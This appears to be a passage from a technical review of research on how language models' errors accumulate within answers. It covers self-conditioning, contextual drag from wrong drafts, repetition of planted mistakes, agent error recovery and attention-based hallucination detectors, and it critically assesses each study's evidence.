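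Degradation here means the relative rise in the error rate, which is the increase divided by the starting rate. The final rate is therefore the starting rate multiplied by one plus the relative rise. A small model that is nearly always wrong at the start has little room to get worse. On FActScore, a set of prompts for biographies, Qwen3-0.6B starts with 97 per cent of its claims unsupported, so its relative rise can be at most about 3 per cent.

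| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 32 |

The 39-fold growth is from 5.8 to 229.6 per cent. Over the same range, the error rate at the end of the answer fell by half. On these biographies, the larger models were therefore more reliable than the smallest ones at both ends of an answer, although the 32-billion-parameter model ended somewhat worse than the 14-billion one. On the 401 open-ended prompts, the rate at the end fell steadily from 72 to 28 per cent. The headline claim fits better with a third set of prompts, on topics people had asked chatbots about, but even there the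 rate at the end fell, if only from 92 to 85 per cent.

The change can also be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an error and the probability of no error, which has no ceiling at 100 per cent. The rise over a biography, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, was 0.72, 0.82, 1.78, 1.12, 1.09 and 1.65. The larger models mostly got worse faster than the two smallest, but there was no steady trend with size.

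The decline within an answer is the firmer finding, though its cause is unclear. A model may get worse because it reads its own errors, an effect known as self-conditioning. Later claims may also be harder, since a biography usually opens with a person's profession and most famous work and leaves the obscure details for later. The statistical fit accounts for some answers being worse than others, but not for claims getting harder within an answer. The labels are also uncertain, because no human checked them and a search can fail to find support for a true but obscure claim.

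### Bias, risk and help from a stronger model

Chakrabarti explains the decline by comparing each model with a larger one, usually from the same family, called the oracle. For a candidate token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O the oracle's. If the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" probabilities of 0.5 each and the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1, δ is −0.59 for "Canberra" and 1.61 for "Sydney". Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the squared disagreement has two parts:

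mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ.

Chakrabarti calls the mean the bias and the variance the risk. In the example, the bias is 0.51, which contributes 0.26 when squared, and the risk is 1.21. The risk is larger because the outcome depends heavily on which token the model draws. Once the model has written "Sydney", the error is part of the context, which Chakrabarti describes as risk turning into bias.

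The equation holds for any two models, so it cannot show that this conversion causes later errors. The oracle can be wrong, and δ is close to zero where both models share a misconception. As models grow from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both the risk and the squared bias shrink, but the squared bias shrinks faster, so the risk's share of the total rises from 31 to 49 per cent.

The paper argues that after a false claim the risk persists while the model's own uncertainty disappears, which would hide the danger from any method that relies on that uncertainty. Both the risk, measured as the standard deviation of δ, and the uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, jump at the start of the first false claim. The entropy falls halfway back in less than one token, while the standard deviation takes three to five. But the entropy then settles about 10 to 45 per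 cent above its level before the claim, and the standard deviation at most 9 per cent above its own, so by this measure the uncertainty persists more than the risk.

To test whether risk causes errors, Chakrabarti had the oracle read along while the model wrote. Wherever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, a program adjusted the model's probabilities for the next two tokens or so. The new probabilities were proportional to

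p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

where μ is the mean of δ. The squared term suppresses tokens whose disagreement is far from the mean. A larger λ suppresses them more, and ν is set so that the mean stays at μ. The program can therefore reduce the risk, for example by half, without changing the bias.

In six models from three families, this lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent. In Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 34.6 to 12.8 per cent. The Qwen and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model, and the figures come from the best of 12 settings, chosen afterwards. Choosing the best setting is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because reducing the risk from the point of disagreement onwards helped in all six models, while increasing it did not help in any of the Qwen and OLMo models.

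The experiment shows that a larger model can steer a smaller one away from errors. Keeping the bias fixed limits how much of the oracle's knowledge reaches the smaller model, but the adjustment to each token still depends on the oracle's predictions. Chakrabarti calls the results a ceiling, because a practical system would not have the oracle. The program also intervenes at every major disagreement, so it may prevent each error separately. That would lower the error rate even if no error caused another.

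A narrower test looked at pairs of consecutive false claims. The program changed only the tokens between the two, and 21 to 60 per cent of the second claims were no longer false. But Chakrabarti had selected only pairs in which the second claim was false, so simply drawing a new continuation would also have removed some of the errors. In Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported anyway, and the intervention prevented only 33 to 39 per cent of the second errors. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 40 per cent of such claims are supported anyway, and the intervention prevented 50 to 52 per cent of the second errors. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures are 32 per cent and 21 to 28 per cent. Without a control that redraws the text at random, the test adds little evidence that risk links one error to the next.

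### Swapping internal states between a right and a wrong answer

Akarlar avoided differences in topic by comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, completed each of 61 prompts 20 times with some randomness. A program searched the completions for listed right and wrong phrases. For 27 prompts, it found at least two right and two wrong completions. For example, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model wrote "Naypyidaw" three times and "Yangon", the former capital, 17 times.

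Thirteen of the 27 prompts contain a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe. In those cases the first falsehood comes from the prompt, and a completion can count as a hallucination just for accepting it. One such completion correctly said that the river affects the climate.

The runs that produced right and wrong answers usually diverged at the first generated token. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a wrong answer early. This is to be expected for a question about a capital city, because the first token is already part of the answer.

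The main experiment used activation patching. Akarlar replaced the residual stream at one of the model's 28 layers just after the first generated token, then let the model continue generating. Corruption means putting the state from a run with a wrong answer into a run with a right one, and correction means the reverse. Each test used eight prompts with three trials per prompt, so each percentage is based on 24 trials.

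At the best layer for each, corruption succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials and correction in 33.3 per cent. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 16.0 per cent. Akarlar compares hallucination to an attractor, a region of internal states that the model enters easily and has difficulty leaving. Correction at layer 20 rose from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent when the patch covered four successive tokens instead of one. Akarlar sees this as further evidence that leaving the region takes sustained intervention.

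A simpler explanation for the gap is that the model rarely answers these prompts correctly in any case. When Akarlar reran them without a patch, only 10.4 per cent of the completions were correct. A patch that merely disrupted a correct run, and sent the model back to its usual behaviour, would therefore often produce a wrong answer. Akarlar found that irrelevant patches corrected a wrong run 12.5 per cent of the time, but reports no such control for corruption. Prompts that the model usually gets right would help to separate the explanations. For example, the model named the capital of Kazakhstan correctly 13 times and wrongly four times. If wrong answers are attractors, corruption should still be easier than correction on such prompts. If patches merely return the model to its usual behaviour, correction should be easier.

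The individual percentages are also unstable. Corruption at layer 20 succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials in one series and 58.3 per cent in another that used the same layer and position. The higher figure is the largest of 28 values, and Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory. The difference between the two averages is more trustworthy than either peak, but the missing control is a problem for it too.

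Another part of the study suggests that much of the risk of error exists before the model starts writing. A probe on the residual stream at the end of the prompt predicted the model's error rate with a correlation of 0.78. The probe mainly detected the type of prompt, since within prompt types the correlation was close to zero or negative for questions about invented people and things and for false premises, and uncertain for factual questions. Still, if the prompt largely determines the error rate, several errors in one answer may have a common cause, and one need not have led to another.

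Replacing the residual stream at a position changes both the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added to it, so the patch cannot show how a false token affects later ones. To test attention, an experimenter would have to leave the false token in place and stop later positions from attending to it, or patch the output of particular heads.

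## Experiments on past mistakes in reasoning and multi-step tasks

Arithmetic and puzzles let an experimenter keep the steps about equally difficult, which is hard to do with obscure facts, and check every answer by computation. Long tasks add a problem, because a model that has made many mistakes also has a long text to read, and models often do worse on long texts even when the texts contain no errors.

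### Wrong totals in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total and reported the result. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, and turn 100 required the same kind of addition as turn 1.

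Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. This doesn't yet show that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because a constant error rate of about 4.5 per cent per turn would be enough to produce this result. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t turns without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Half of the runs then contain a mistake after ln 0.5 / ln p turns, which is 69 turns for p = 0.99 and 15 turns for p = 0.955.

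Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of single turns. They counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on.

To separate the effects of length and errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. Because these histories are equally long, any difference in accuracy between them at turn 100 must come from their content. Even after an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is self-conditioning. The paper gives the size of these drops only in graphs.

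Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues claim in one caption that self-conditioning increases with model size. However, the drops are hard to compare, because a model that starts near 100 per cent has more room to fall than one whose accuracy has already fallen with length.

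Copying does not obviously explain self-conditioning here, because the correct total keeps changing and an old wrong total is rarely a plausible answer at turn 100. The result fits better with the ideal predictor described earlier, which predicts more errors from a source that has already made some. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. A simpler possibility is that contradictory totals leave the model with no clear number to add to.

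Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when the software kept only the most recent turns in the context. Older turns can be removed in this task because a model needs only the last total from its past answers. The gain may not come entirely from removing errors, since a shorter history also reduces the loss of accuracy caused by length itself. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn was less successful. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows. Qwen3 models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

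Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Gemma3 models that were only told to think step by step still self-conditioned when the history contained faulty reasoning.

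### Wrong drafts of a solution

Reasoning gave much less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. In the control condition, a model received only the problem. In the others, it also received one or two wrong solutions, with instructions to check each one step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. They call the loss of accuracy that the wrong solutions cause "contextual drag".

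The drafts were real mistakes by the three open-weight models that did best on the task, so a model might read its own error or another model's. Cheng and colleagues removed the reasoning that led to each draft. They kept only problems that these three models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. In the table, AIME24 and HMMT24 are mathematics competitions, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge and CRUXEval-I tests reasoning about code.

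| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME24 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5 | AIME24 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT24 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CRUXEval-I | 89.2% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

The AIME24 results come from only ten problems, each answered 16 times, so the contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 could change with other problems. GPT-5 lost about six points on two other competitions. The evidence is firmer for the four tasks outside competition mathematics, which had between 132 and 653 problems each. A single wrong draft lowered the accuracy of all eight open-weight models on every one of these tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not test the proprietary models on them because of the cost.

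The experiment lacks a control like the correct history in the running-sum task. A model given a draft has a longer prompt and must also check the draft. A correct draft would be a poor control because it gives away the answer, but a draft that solves a different problem would have shown how much the extra text and the checking hurt performance by themselves.

Telling a model to check a wrong draft may lower its accuracy considerably. Given a wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B solved 17.5 per cent of the AIME24 problems with the instruction to check it and 41.3 per cent without the instruction. About two-thirds of its loss in accuracy therefore depended on the instruction. The instruction can also help: on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Nemotron-32B scored 49.4 per cent with it and 39.4 per cent without it.

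Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what models take from a wrong draft. The player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. An expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one into the other. For example, 8 × (2 + 4 + 3) is 72, but changing the second plus to a minus gives 8 × (2 + 4 − 3), which is 24, so the distance between the two expressions is 1.

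Models produced expressions closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they had no draft. The prompt had allowed them to reuse sound ideas, but removing that permission made little difference. The draft therefore influenced the structure of the new answer, though this influence may not always have been harmful, since, as in the example, a correct solution can be only one change away from a wrong one.

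Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention may make models more likely to reuse patterns from the draft, and that attention-based architectures cannot truly reset their reasoning. They did not measure attention weights or test a model without attention, so this remains a conjecture.

### Warnings, cleaning and retraining

A wrong draft might lower accuracy only because the model does not detect the error. To test this, Cheng and colleagues stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and must not be copied. They conclude that this warning is not enough, because accuracy mostly stayed below the level without a draft, but the results varied by model and task. In Nemotron-32B, the warning recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on every task. GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing from it on AIME24, but its accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 41.6 to 74.4 per cent, close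 to the 78.3 per cent it reached without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning on all four mathematics competitions, falling from 43.8 to 25.0 per cent on AIME24.

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models tested did better with a wrong draft that was labelled as wrong than with no draft. Nemotron-32B scored 80.3 per cent with the draft and 67.2 per cent without it. A likely reason is that the questions are multiple-choice, so knowing that one option is wrong makes it easier to choose among the rest.

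Cheng and colleagues also analysed separately the answers in which a model had judged the draft to be wrong. On AIME24, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3 per cent in these cases, up from 83.8 per cent without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5 per cent, down from 51.9 per cent. Models probably spot errors more often on problems that they can solve, which would raise both models' scores in these cases. Nemotron-32B's gain is therefore weak evidence that reading an error helped. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is stronger evidence that reading an error hurt, because it appeared despite this advantage. On the Game of 24, however, GPT-OSS-20B's score did not fall when it had recognised the error.

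Two remedies clean up the draft before the model uses it. In one, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised version. In the other, it writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then keeps only the draft's steps that are correct and fit the strategy. This filtering usually worked better on tasks outside mathematics. It raised GPT-OSS-20B from 16.9 to 43.7 per cent on GPQA, close to the 47.0 per cent it reached without a draft. Part of that gain comes from dropping the instruction to check the draft, since that change alone raised the score to 26.7 per cent. On MMLU-Redux, filtering did not help Qwen3-32B, which stayed near 40 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent without a draft.

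Both methods also run the model several times on each problem. On one mathematics competition, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0 per cent with filtering and 80.4 per cent without any draft. The extra computation, or the strategy written in advance, may account for some of the difference.

The last remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. The examples taught it to reuse a correct draft and, after finding a mistake, to start again without using the draft. Accuracy with a wrong draft improved on all four competitions but stayed below accuracy without a draft, and the model became worse at using correct drafts.

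| Competition | No draft | Wrong draft | After fine-tuning | No fine-tuning and no instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| AIME25 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 46.6% |
| HMMT24 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 30.1% |
| HMMT25 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 42.3% |

As the last column shows, on AIME24 leaving out the instruction to check the draft did at least as well as fine-tuning, and on the other three it did much better. How the prompt directs this model to the error appears to matter a great deal.

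### Why reasoning protects models in one experiment only

Both papers tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, so their disagreement over reasoning models does not come from testing different model families. The models were stable on the running-sum task, but a wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME24 from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

One difference is that Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine the mistakes, while a model adding up numbers can ignore its earlier answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the instruction to check raised Qwen3-32B's score to only 43.8 per cent. However, the prompt without that instruction still asked the model to decide whether to use the draft.

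The content of the mistakes probably matters more. A wrong total contains nothing useful to the model, which can work out the right one from the list of words and numbers. A wrong draft is a plausible attempt at the problem the model has to solve, and may contain several correct steps. Cheng and colleagues also chose problems on which strong models sometimes fail, and a model that can easily work out the answer has less need for someone else's attempt. Putting wrong drafts of easy problems into the context, or wrong totals into a harder calculation, would help to separate the effects of difficulty and content.

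### The same wrong answer, several times over

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model can simply repeat an earlier mistake, which it cannot do in the running sum. The user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the exchange repeats up to ten times without correction. The user then asks the question once more. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked the wrong answer at random from the incorrect options, so the model often would not have chosen it.

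Averaged over six sets of questions, three small open-weight models lost 10 to 42 per cent of their accuracy after one such exchange and 24 to 62 per cent after five. In the larger models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong answers attributed to the assistant lowered accuracy on spatial reasoning problems by 37 per cent on average. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 39 per cent.

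The models often chose the wrong answer that the researchers had planted. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so if the planted answer had no effect, about a third of a model's errors would match it by chance. The share was much higher and grew with repetition. Nam and colleagues also asked each of 50 questions 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks all four equally often.

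| Model | Errors matching the planted answer, after two exchanges | After ten | Entropy with no history | After ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |

The fall in entropy, which Nam and colleagues describe as growing confidence, more precisely shows that the answers became more uniform, as they would if the model copied what it had read. The planted mistakes also affected questions that a model had answered reliably, since its original accuracy on a question barely predicted its accuracy after them.

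Entropy also fell when the planted answers were correct, so the effect does not depend on falsehood. Replies also became less varied on real users' questions that have no single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only about 8 after one of its own replies had appeared five times in the history. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown a correct program five times as its own earlier answer. On three of five programming problems, it then wrote a single solution in all 50 attempts.

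Much of pigeonholing may therefore be contextual entrainment, the tendency of tokens to become more probable once they have appeared in the context. That would fit the claim that attention draws on false text as readily as true text, but Nam and colleagues did not measure attention. Another possible explanation is that repetition is a sensible prediction when an assistant has already given the same answer five times and the user has never objected.

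The same paper's training experiments are relevant to the suggestion that reinforcement learning made the Qwen3 models robust. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to questions with no planted mistakes, gave little protection. After three planted mistakes, Gemma2-2B scored 3.5 per cent on GPQA before this training and 4.0 per cent after it, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training with planted mistakes in the context raised its score to 33.8 per cent.

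That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that had learned only to avoid the option named in the context, and guessed among the other three, would score 33 per cent. Training with planted mistakes raised scores more on some social reasoning tests, but Nam and colleagues report that it did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. The comparison with Qwen3 is also loose, because these were small models without Qwen3's long reasoning.

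### Agents that can see the results of their mistakes

In most of these experiments, nothing in the context reveals that an earlier answer was wrong. An agent, a language model that operates software to carry out a task, usually gets some feedback, however. If it clicks on the wrong field and types, the next screenshot may show the text in the wrong place.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents working in browsers, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. Of the 1,403 errors identified, the agents corrected 725, or 52 per cent, without outside help and often within a few steps. The share was 55 per cent in tasks that involved operating a computer and 33 per cent in a separate set of web tasks. The web task records had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries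 harder to confirm.

In one example, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem one step later and eventually reopened the airline's website. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, however, the agent resolved the error without any identifiable moment of recognition. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product from the information it already had.

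A recovery rate of 52 per cent shows that many errors do not persist, but it is compatible with self-conditioning. An agent could recover from most of its mistakes and still make more mistakes than it would have with an error-free history.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in records of agents that had failed. They estimate that an agent repeated a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output in 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (a simulated household). The records show that mistakes recurred, but they can't show that the agent would have avoided the later ones without the first. The researchers also note that correctness is a subjective judgement in such tasks.

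Duan and colleagues report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later error of the same type. This is plausible because the context then contains the correction as well as the mistake. However, the finding comes from comparing errors within the recorded runs, and agents that recover once may be working on easier tasks. An experimenter could test the effect by deleting the first error and its correction before the second error occurs.

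Deleting the record of an agent's error is risky because the agent's action may also have changed something outside the text. This risk does not exist in the running sum, where a wrong total exists only in the text. If software had deleted the record of the agent typing "SEA" into the address bar, the browser would still have shown the wrong page, and the agent would have had no explanation for it. A past error can mislead an agent that treats it as an example to follow, but the agent can also use it to see what has failed and what still needs repair. For that purpose, a short note that the attempt failed and what it changed may be enough, without the faulty reasoning.

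## Attention weights measured in text-only models

Wrong drafts and wrong totals can lower a model's accuracy, but experiments that compare only outputs do not show what the attention heads were doing. Developers of hallucination detectors record the attention weights while a model writes or reads a text, then train a classifier on them to tell supported statements from unsupported ones.

One head's attention weights form a table, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. If a model has written "Sydney" by mistake, the row for "Sydney" shows where the head attended from that token, and the column shows how much weight later positions give it. The claim that hallucinated text gets extra weight is about columns, but most detectors use rows.

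### Why generated text gains weight as it grows

If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n prompt tokens and t generated tokens, each token gets 1/(n + t), and the generated text gets t/(n + t) in total. With a prompt of 900 tokens, that share is 10 per cent after 100 generated tokens and 50 per cent after 900, whether or not anything in the text is false. If errors also become more common as a text goes on, the error rate and the attention to generated text will rise together even if neither affects the other.

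*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) presents a hallucination detector that adds up the attention weight on a source passage. Its classifier also receives the passage's share of the total length, so that it can learn what weight is typical for that share.

Another remedy is to compare the average weight per token, which is the same for prompt and generated tokens at any length if attention is even. Real heads rarely attend so evenly, however. For example, a head might always give half its weight to a 1,000-token prompt and half to the generated text. A prompt token then gets 0.0005 on average, while a generated token gets 0.05 when there are ten of them but only 0.001 when there are 500. Weight seems to shift towards the prompt as the text grows, although the split stays the same. Averaging therefore fully corrects for length only if attention is even.

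### The lookback ratio

The best-known detector of this kind uses such averages. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that models depart from a source when they attend too little to it and too much to their own text. For each head and each generated token, they calculate

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)),

where A(context) is the average weight on a prompt token and A(new) the average weight on a token generated so far. Even attention gives 0.5, and a lower ratio means more weight on the model's own text. The imaginary head above would have a ratio of 0.01 after ten tokens and 0.33 after 500.

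Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions using documents. GPT-4o marked the parts of the output that the source did not support, and human annotators agreed with it on 97 per cent of 70 sampled summaries. The model has 1,024 heads, so each passage has 1,024 ratios, one per head, each averaged over the passage's tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these ratios whether the passage was hallucinated.

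The researchers measured the detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random hallucinated passage as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When the start and end of each passage were marked, the detector scored 0.85 after training on questions and testing on summaries, and 0.82 the other way round. Both scores fell to 0.66 on arbitrary eight-token windows, which are closer to practical use. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors did about as well on the marked passages but scored only 0.58 and 0.59 on the windows.

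The detector also improved the model's output. At each step the model wrote eight candidate continuations, and the program kept the one the detector scored best. The share of correct summaries on a new set of articles rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. The program chose between texts without changing any attention weights, so the gain does not show that attention caused the errors.

For some heads, the regression associated more weight on generated text with supported statements. The 100 heads with the strongest association of this kind scored 0.74 and 0.73 on their own, almost as well as the 100 with the strongest opposite association. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that these heads keep a text consistent with itself. However, Matys and colleagues found that the heads' weights are strongly correlated, so the sign a regression gives to one head may not match that head's own relationship with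 errors.

The lookback ratio measures attention from a token and sums the weight on all generated text, so a low ratio does not show whether that weight fell on true or false sentences. Matys and colleagues point out that a model computes its attention weights before it draws the next token, so the weights at that step are the same whether it goes on to write "Canberra" or "Sydney". If the choice was due to chance, the error can affect attention only from the next step. They therefore suggest describing each token by the weights of the step that follows it.

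Later comparisons were less favourable to the detector. Matys and colleagues retrained it on their own data from the same Llama 2 model. After training on questions, it scored 0.68 on news summaries, close to the original result, but after training on summaries, it scored 0.52 on questions, hardly better than guessing. Their simpler method, which sums the weights on the passage, scored 0.71 and 0.66 in the same two tests.

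Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, retrained the detector to label single tokens in RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model outputs with the unsupported parts marked. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that are flagged. With windows of eight tokens, the detector scored 0.21 on question answering, 0.01 on descriptions of businesses and 0 on summaries, because it labelled almost everything as supported. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a token, so these low scores do not prove that the ratios contain no information. *LEMON* (2026), which monitors models that its detector was not trained on, still computes the same ratio.

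### Errors late in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied how errors and attention change as a summary progresses. Four models summarised Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A program split each sentence into single facts, and an entailment model scored each fact by the part of the source that supported it best. Yang and colleagues divided every summary into fifths and compared the last fifth with the average of the other four. The table gives the mean drop over the eight article lengths, on a scale from 0 to 100.

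| Model | Drop in short summaries | Drop in long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Faithfulness mostly declined at the end of summaries, except in Mistral's long ones. Yang and colleagues say the decline is worse in long summaries, but on average this is true only for Llama and Qwen, and the difference is small. Some of the decline may come from the scoring, because a closing sentence often combines several points, and a fact that rests on two parts of the source can get a low score against each. The faithfulness of human-written news summaries did not decline at the end, but those summaries may not have had closing sentences that combine several points.

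Yang and colleagues compared attention in Llama and Mistral to explain the decline. They report that Llama gave the final sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first and middle sentences, while Mistral gave all three similar amounts. They conclude that more attention to generated text correlates with more hallucination.

It is unclear which direction of attention they measured. Their formula averages the weights from each block of 100 tokens to a summary sentence, which would be the blocks' attention to the sentence. But the blocks include the source article, which can't attend to the summary after it because of the causal mask. They describe the result as each block's contribution to the sentence, which better fits the sentence's attention to the blocks.

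Position is a problem whether the figure measures attention to a sentence or attention from it. Attention to the final sentence can come only from within that sentence, over very short distances, whereas the first sentence's average includes many distant positions. Attention from the final sentence can go to the whole summary before it, whereas the first sentence has almost nothing before it. Neither measure compares false sentences with true ones.

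Even a clean measurement would not establish a cause, because there are only two models. Llama and Mistral also differ in training data, vocabulary and fine-tuning, and each of these differences could explain the contrast as well as attention does. Even if attention were unrelated to faithfulness, one model would probably still show stronger late attention, and there would be a 50% chance that it was the one with the larger decline. The cause could also run the other way if a model falls back on its own text when it has little left to summarise. Comparing Mistral's short summaries, which do decline at the end, with its long ones would at least keep the model the same.

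Yang and colleagues also tried several remedies on Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles. A decoding method that aims to keep the output closer to the context raised faithfulness in the first four fifths of the summary from 0.73–0.75 to 0.77–0.82, but left the last fifth at 0.64. If the late errors occurred because the source had too little influence, the last fifth should have improved too. Summarising the article in pieces and merging the results worked better, raising the last fifth to 0.75. This approach shortens both the source and the output at each step, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

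### Attention from hallucinated tokens

Some attention heads usually give a high weight to the token just before the current one. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that this weight can drop at a hallucinated token. When asked what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*, Llama-3.1-8B answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. The weight that one of these heads gave to the preceding token fell sharply at "falcon".

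Vazhentsev and colleagues then compared the model's ten best and ten worst answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, that weight was clearly lower in the bad answers. The difference largely disappeared in the average over all heads and in the weight on tokens more than two places back. They suggest that a hallucinating model relies on general expectations about what comes next instead of on the immediate context. Wording could also matter, since a head that helps to continue a phrase should put less weight on the preceding token whenever a new phrase begins, and twenty answers are too few to rule this out.

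Their detector uses the weight to carry doubt forward from one token to the next. The confidence in token i is

cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁,

where pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.6 gets a confidence of 0.72 if the confidence in the preceding token was 0.9, but only 0.51 if it was 0.2. A fluent continuation of a doubtful start therefore remains suspect. In tests with nine models and twelve datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues report better results than 15 other methods. This supports the formula as a whole, including the token probabilities, and is weaker evidence about attention alone.

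A drop in the weight on the preceding token can be consistent with the lookback hypothesis, in which hallucinating models attend more to their own text, because the lost weight may go to generated text further back. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) fits the hypothesis better. Its method divides a prediction among the earlier tokens according to their contribution, which is a closer measure of influence than attention weight. In the examples it shows, hallucinated tokens depended mainly on earlier words in the same sentence, as "the" and "which" do, whereas ordinary content words also depended on distant parts of the context.

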